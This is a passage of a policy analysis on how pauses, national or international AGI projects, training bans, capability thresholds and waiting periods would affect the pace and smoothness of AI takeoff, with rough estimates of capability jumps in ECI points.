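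A single project would therefore need its own reasons to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on how the US government might run one, includes among its priorities keeping the flexibility to turn away from rapid development and continuously evaluating whether the project is on track to control systems more intelligent than people. Both would be policies that a later government could change.

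### When a pause causes a jump

A pause by one of several labs does not stop the public frontier from advancing. While Anthropic held back Mythos, OpenAI set three records. If a single project paused, there would be no other lab to continue the work, at least within its territory. Chips would still arrive, and researchers might still find better methods. This unused potential, called an overhang, could allow a sudden jump when work resumed.

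Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, and the leading company's to grow 3.4-fold a year because its share would also rise. At those rates, the world's stock would grow by half during a six-month pause, and the leading company's by about 84%. A project that already had nearly all the chips could barely increase its share, so its compute would grow only about as fast as the world's total.

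By the earlier conversion, multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points, and better methods add about 3.6 points every six months. The table shows how much better the first model after the pause could be than the last one before it, ignoring training time.

| What continues during a six-month pause | Leading company with a rising share of chips | Project that already has nearly all the chips |
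|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 points |
| Chip deliveries | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Chip deliveries and research on methods | 7.5 | 6.2 |

In the bottom row, the project ends up where it would have been without the pause. It has had six months to study its old model, but it has skipped the intermediate models it would otherwise have built. Its first new model is therefore a step about three times as large as the average step from one record to the next since GPT-4. With a two-year pause, the step would be about 25 points, as large as the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.2 Pro.

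These are upper limits for the methods, because researchers can't fully test an idea for very large models without training one. Also, if chips sit idle for six months, that computing time is lost, and only the growth in the number of chips carries over.

AI Impacts would not call such a step a discontinuity, since its method subtracts the years that passed without progress. A pause would push the frontier above its old trend only if it sped up the work. That could happen if the project moved its training chips to experiments and found better methods sooner. It could also happen if the pause had banned the use of AI in AI research and the government lifted the ban all at once. Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely in that case.

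Smaller pauses may already have enlarged the steps that the public sees. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record from 169 to 174. OpenAI's score is not public, but if GPT-6.1 would have scored between the two, OpenAI's caution turned two moderate steps into one larger one.

An overhang also makes it more tempting to break a pause. In a discussion of how a treaty might work, AI 2027 suggests that a hidden cluster with 5% of the earlier compute could do research at only about 5% of the earlier speed. Over a six-month pause, that would add less than half a point. But anyone who had legally stockpiled chips could take the whole step at once by restarting first, so competing companies coming out of a shared pause would all have a reason to hurry.

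A worldwide project could avoid this by resuming gradually. After six months it could train three models in turn, each about 2 points better than the last, and study each for two months before starting the next. It would not fall behind a rival by taking longer. But new chips would keep arriving, so the project would never use up its spare capacity unless it bought fewer of them. While that capacity remained, a new director who wanted faster results could use it all at once.

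## How the proposals for a single project would set its pace

Whether a new director could use that spare capacity all at once would depend on the rules set by the project's founders. The rules that matter most for the shape of takeoff cover who sets the speed, what would make them slow the project down, what outsiders learn, and what happens to competing developers. Most published plans for a single project are more specific about beating or banning rivals than about when the project would slow down.

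### National projects meant to win a race

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into something like a joint venture with the government and the cloud-computing companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

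Officials would set the pace, and Aschenbrenner wants them to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety. He gives no rule for when they should do so, but he describes a decision they might face. Safety measurements are ambiguous, someone suggests delaying the next training run by three months, and then spies report that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He fears that regulation would be too slow for such a year, which he compares to fighting a war. He may be right, but without a fixed rule, any official who wants a delay would have to persuade the others each time.

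The timing Aschenbrenner expects would make a jump more likely. He thinks Washington will act after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, when AI may already be doing much of the research. By the earlier arithmetic, pooling the labs' chips would add about 8 ECI points now, but 20 or even 80 once AI advances strongly accelerate further AI research. Aschenbrenner would prefer to start a couple of years earlier, to allow time for security and for building a working merged lab. An early merger would also produce a smaller jump.

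Outsiders would learn little until the emergency was over. Companies would then develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used its bomber experience to build the 707 airliner. With AI, the public could go without several years of progress and then receive it quickly.

A government that owned the only project would also have to restrain itself. Today, officials can investigate a company, competitors can expose its accidents, and its staff can leave for another lab. Aschenbrenner replies that private developers have weaker checks than the state. He notes that the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test, whereas courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have constrained governments for centuries. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. These institutions guard against abuse of power, but a project that went too fast with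 the approval of the president and Congress would not break any law.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top defence priority for their supplies. The recommendation includes no condition for slowing down. But it refers to companies in the plural, so Congress could follow it by paying several competing labs. That might speed up frontier AI development without removing the competition that helps to keep progress smooth.

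In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined how a national project could fail. The brothers, who run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, so the United States has no lead until it secures them. If so, merging the labs would not give developers more time for safety work unless it also stopped the theft.

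The project would keep assessing how well its methods of controlling AI worked, and would take the results into account when deciding which capabilities to develop and when. But Harris and Harris want to balance this against "an imperative for speed". They would also gain time by using new AI capabilities, as these became available, to disrupt adversaries' projects. To prevent any one person or group from using the technology unchecked, they propose safeguards like those in the nuclear chain of command.

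The proposals' security plan could accidentally cause a jump in AI capabilities. It calls for a new data centre with security built in from the start, because security can't be added properly later. If the government moved all the labs' work there at once, the project might train nothing large for months and then have all its chips available on the same day. Moving one team at a time would avoid this.

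In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that rivals would not accept a national bid for dominance. They expect other states to sabotage it, first with spies and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

This threat could make takeoff more gradual, since a government that feared sabotage might avoid sudden advances. But rivals would have to know how capable the project's models were, and they could learn little about that from its data centres. If they could not tell, they might attack a project that was going slowly, or fail to notice one that was about to advance suddenly. The threat would also give a government a reason to hide its best results, which would make takeoff less smooth.

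#### Calls to nationalize the companies

The nationalization campaign of autumn 2026 had a different motive. Ackerman (2026) wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* after readers mistook his earlier column for a call for a bailout. He explained that he wanted the left to expropriate a dangerous industry that was embedding itself in the security state. He also objected to letting companies choose when the government steps in. By his account, Anthropic thinks regulators should block a model's release only if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

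Public ownership would remove shareholders' interest in speed but not the military's. An agency with a mandate to protect jobs and civil liberties would run the same laboratories very differently from one with a mandate to beat China. Shareholders may care less about speed than people assume. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though a single day's price change is weak evidence.

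### International projects and bans

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organization governments founded in the 1960s to run the first global satellite communications network. The United States would make the day-to-day decisions, and other members would have real influence over only a few. Forethought thinks this would make the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. But it also means one government would normally set the pace. The other members could slow the project only if pace were one of the few decisions they shared.

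A separate note in the series proposes that when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds, the United States pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. At the old pace, a month of progress is about 1.25 ECI points, so the pause would help diplomats more than safety researchers. Forethought says it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

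Another of its ideas would do more to prevent a jump. An international project would limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and would promote helpful ones such as forecasting. This would weaken the feedback loop while other abilities kept improving. Forethought isn't sure that developers can separate dangerous abilities from helpful ones. Claude Fable 5.2 improved at robot tasks that Anthropic says it never trained the model for, which suggests that separating them would be difficult. Lifting the limit after several years would also risk the hard takeoff that Christiano expected if a ban on AI-assisted research ended suddenly.

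Forethought also warns that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It therefore wants a coalition of democracies to run the project under explicitly temporary arrangements. An expiry date would at least require the members to vote again on how fast to develop AI.

#### A worldwide monopoly and its hidden rivals

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still develop narrow AI, which does one kind of task. The consortium would focus on safety, be highly secure, and share the benefits among its members. It could develop AI as slowly as it chose, but its high security might mean that the public saw its progress only in large steps.

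A secret project outside the monopoly would limit how long the monopoly could go slowly. Suppose the monopoly has pooled the five American labs' chips and then stops development completely, while a secret project has the equivalent of half a million H100s. By the earlier conversion, the secret project starts about 16 points behind. If its methods improve as fast as the whole industry's do now, it gains 7 points a year and catches up in a little over two years. A single secret team would probably improve its methods more slowly and take longer to catch up. If it stole the monopoly's best model, it would catch up almost immediately.

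The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would prevent such a contest by stopping anyone from building frontier AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, and monitor somewhat smaller ones. Inspectors would track AI chips, and the treaty would prohibit research that led toward superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further in one respect, by permanently outlawing superintelligent AI.

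The treaty's ban on research would reduce the jump in capabilities when the ban ended, because chips would accumulate but methods would not improve. At the growth rate used earlier for the world's compute, the extra chips would add about 5 ECI points for each year of the ban, or 50 over a decade. Governments that wanted a gradual restart would need to limit chip production as well, or raise the compute limit in small steps.

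### A monopoly on the largest training runs

A central project that did only the largest training runs would preserve some competition, since much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining. Companies could start from the same central model, compete to make similar improvements, and release them at different times.

Suppose half of a year's 15-point gain comes from new central models and half from the companies' later training. If the project publishes one model a year, the public sees one 7.5-point step and many small ones, instead of the single 15-point step it would see if the project did everything itself. The even split is invented, but any realistic split would still smooth progress somewhat.

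For this to work, the companies would need enough compute for later training, which has become expensive. If the law counted that training toward the limit, the project would control most of the progress. If it didn't, companies could use later training to push the frontier well beyond anything the project had approved.

A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. If companies could use a thirtieth of the project's compute, they would begin about 22 points behind a project model trained with the same methods. But with methods becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit would match the project's original model after about three years. The legislature would have to lower the limit regularly, which would be unpopular with the companies it restricted.

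### Speed limits for many firms

Other proposals would keep the companies separate and limit how fast any of them could advance. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Townhall. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting evaluators in every lab, then setting common limits in the democracies, and then negotiating with China. Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

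His November outline for a law is more specific. Diario TI reports that companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they started to train it or use it internally. Regulators could then learn of an internal lead long before a release. The 60-to-90-day wait before companies could use a new model for AI research would slow the feedback loop directly. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, adding 90 days to each six-month cycle lowers the maximum growth of an extra gain from 44% a year to 28%. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would lower it only to 40%. The real effects would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

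The mathematician Olle Häggström was almost speechless at how inadequate he found the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, too little to achieve Amodei's goal of the extra year or two that he says would matter. Under the law Amodei proposes, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly that long and so could achieve his goal.

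A waiting period does not limit the size of any single step, because a company could still train a model 20 points better than its last. Capability thresholds might limit it, and OpenAI proposes a series of them, with progress measured by perplexity and other tests. It thinks a model should pass the first threshold only if people can still monitor it. OpenAI also wants to limit how far AI can surpass people, and that limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

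#### How far apart the thresholds are

Thresholds could make jumps smaller or larger, depending on how far apart the thresholds are. If regulators set only one and it holds the leading company back for six months, the first model to pass could be 7.5 points better than the previous one, as it could after any six-month pause. Closely spaced thresholds would make developers stop and test each intermediate model. At its recent pace, OpenAI would reach a threshold about every seven weeks if they were 0.02 apart in log-perplexity. Neither OpenAI's November statement nor Amodei's outline contains any numbers.

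Measuring only perplexity would also miss jumps like the one reasoning models produced. A developer doesn't know exactly how good a model will be until after training, so a single training run could pass two or three thresholds at once. The rule would have to apply to the planned size of a training run as well as to the finished model.

#### The White House accord and a compute pledge

The accord that the companies signed at the White House in September is mostly about letting outsiders see developers' work. It commits each developer to embed outside evaluators, according to a Townhall column by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. The evaluators can discover an internal lead, but finding one does not slow anyone down.

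Thayer would add a pledge that each developer use at least 75% of its compute to serve customers and researchers. He cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40% that way. Cutting research compute from 60% to 25% of the total would set a developer back about 5.7 ECI points by the earlier conversion, or four and a half months of progress. The delay would happen only once, because the remaining research compute would still grow every year. Developers could also switch chips back to research at short notice, so breaking the pledge would restore the 5.7 points in a jump.

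#### Antitrust law

Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might violate US competition law. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harms. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from joint safety testing. Federal agencies could address this by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, a remedy described in Lawfare.

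Another article in Lawfare argues that a joint pause is the hardest case. It quotes a leading developer that expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs in democratic countries could agree on limits. Thayer calls the companies' request dubious and thinks the accord makes it unnecessary. He has a point about evaluators, since each company can accept them without an agreement with its competitors. But with a shared speed limit, every company needs to know that the others will keep to it.

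A law that imposed the limit would solve this without a waiver, because the companies would be obeying a regulator. A broad waiver might make progress less smooth. Felstead counts pooling resources among the useful forms of cooperation, and if several labs pooled their chips for one large run, they would produce the same step as a merger would.

#### China and verification

Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that anyone could verify the third, a limit on the rate of self-improvement. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Amodei takes the SALT agreements as his model, but those limited missiles, which satellites can count, while no satellite can tell what a data centre's chips are doing.

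The newspaper also describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The leader may also pause while the laggard sprints, a situation that ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

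This matters as much for a merged American project as for separate companies. Cutting off China's chips might lengthen the project's lead, but it would not persuade China to stop. In September, neither government seemed interested in the slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

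#### Who would enforce the limits

Critics suspect that the leading companies would write the limits to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't trust him to set the pace, since Anthropic is winning the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises the same concern as David Sacks about smaller competitors and also questions the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts see political and financial motives in the companies' warnings.

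If the critics are right, the industry could end up as two or three large companies with a friendly regulator. Government funding for the evaluators would reduce that danger. thezvi objects to the race itself, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also induces others to race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

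### Rules that would limit the size of a step

A proposal can promise caution without limiting how much more capable each model may be than the last. The table separates the best existing system from what the public sees.

| Design | What limits the frontier's next step | What limits the step the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| National project to beat China | Officials' judgment | Nothing until the emergency ends |
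| US-led international project | Other members, if they have a vote on pace | Whatever the members agree to publish |
| Worldwide monopoly | Its own rules | Its own rules |
| Ban on large training runs | The ban, until it ends | The ban, until it ends |
| Monopoly on large runs only | The central project's rules | Companies' releases between central models |
| Waiting period for AI research | Nothing, but growth is slower | Competitors' releases |
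| Widely spaced thresholds | Little, and delays may enlarge the step | Competitors that have not reached the threshold |
| Closely spaced thresholds | The distance between thresholds | The same, plus competitors' releases |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | Nothing, unless they can publish |

Closely spaced thresholds are the only design here that would directly limit the size of each step while letting progress continue. They don't require a merger, but a single project could follow them more easily than competing companies could, because it would not have to worry about a rival that ignored them. For example, it could train only models that it expected to score at most 5 points above the last one its inspectors had tested.

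A national project could also drop a rule limiting its pace more easily than companies could. If it wanted to skip a test during a crisis, the government that had written the rule could waive it, perhaps in secret. Companies under a speed limit would have to persuade a regulator that did not share their profits, and their competitors would object to any exception. An international project would fall between the two if other members could veto exceptions, but the United States would give up the most by granting them that veto.
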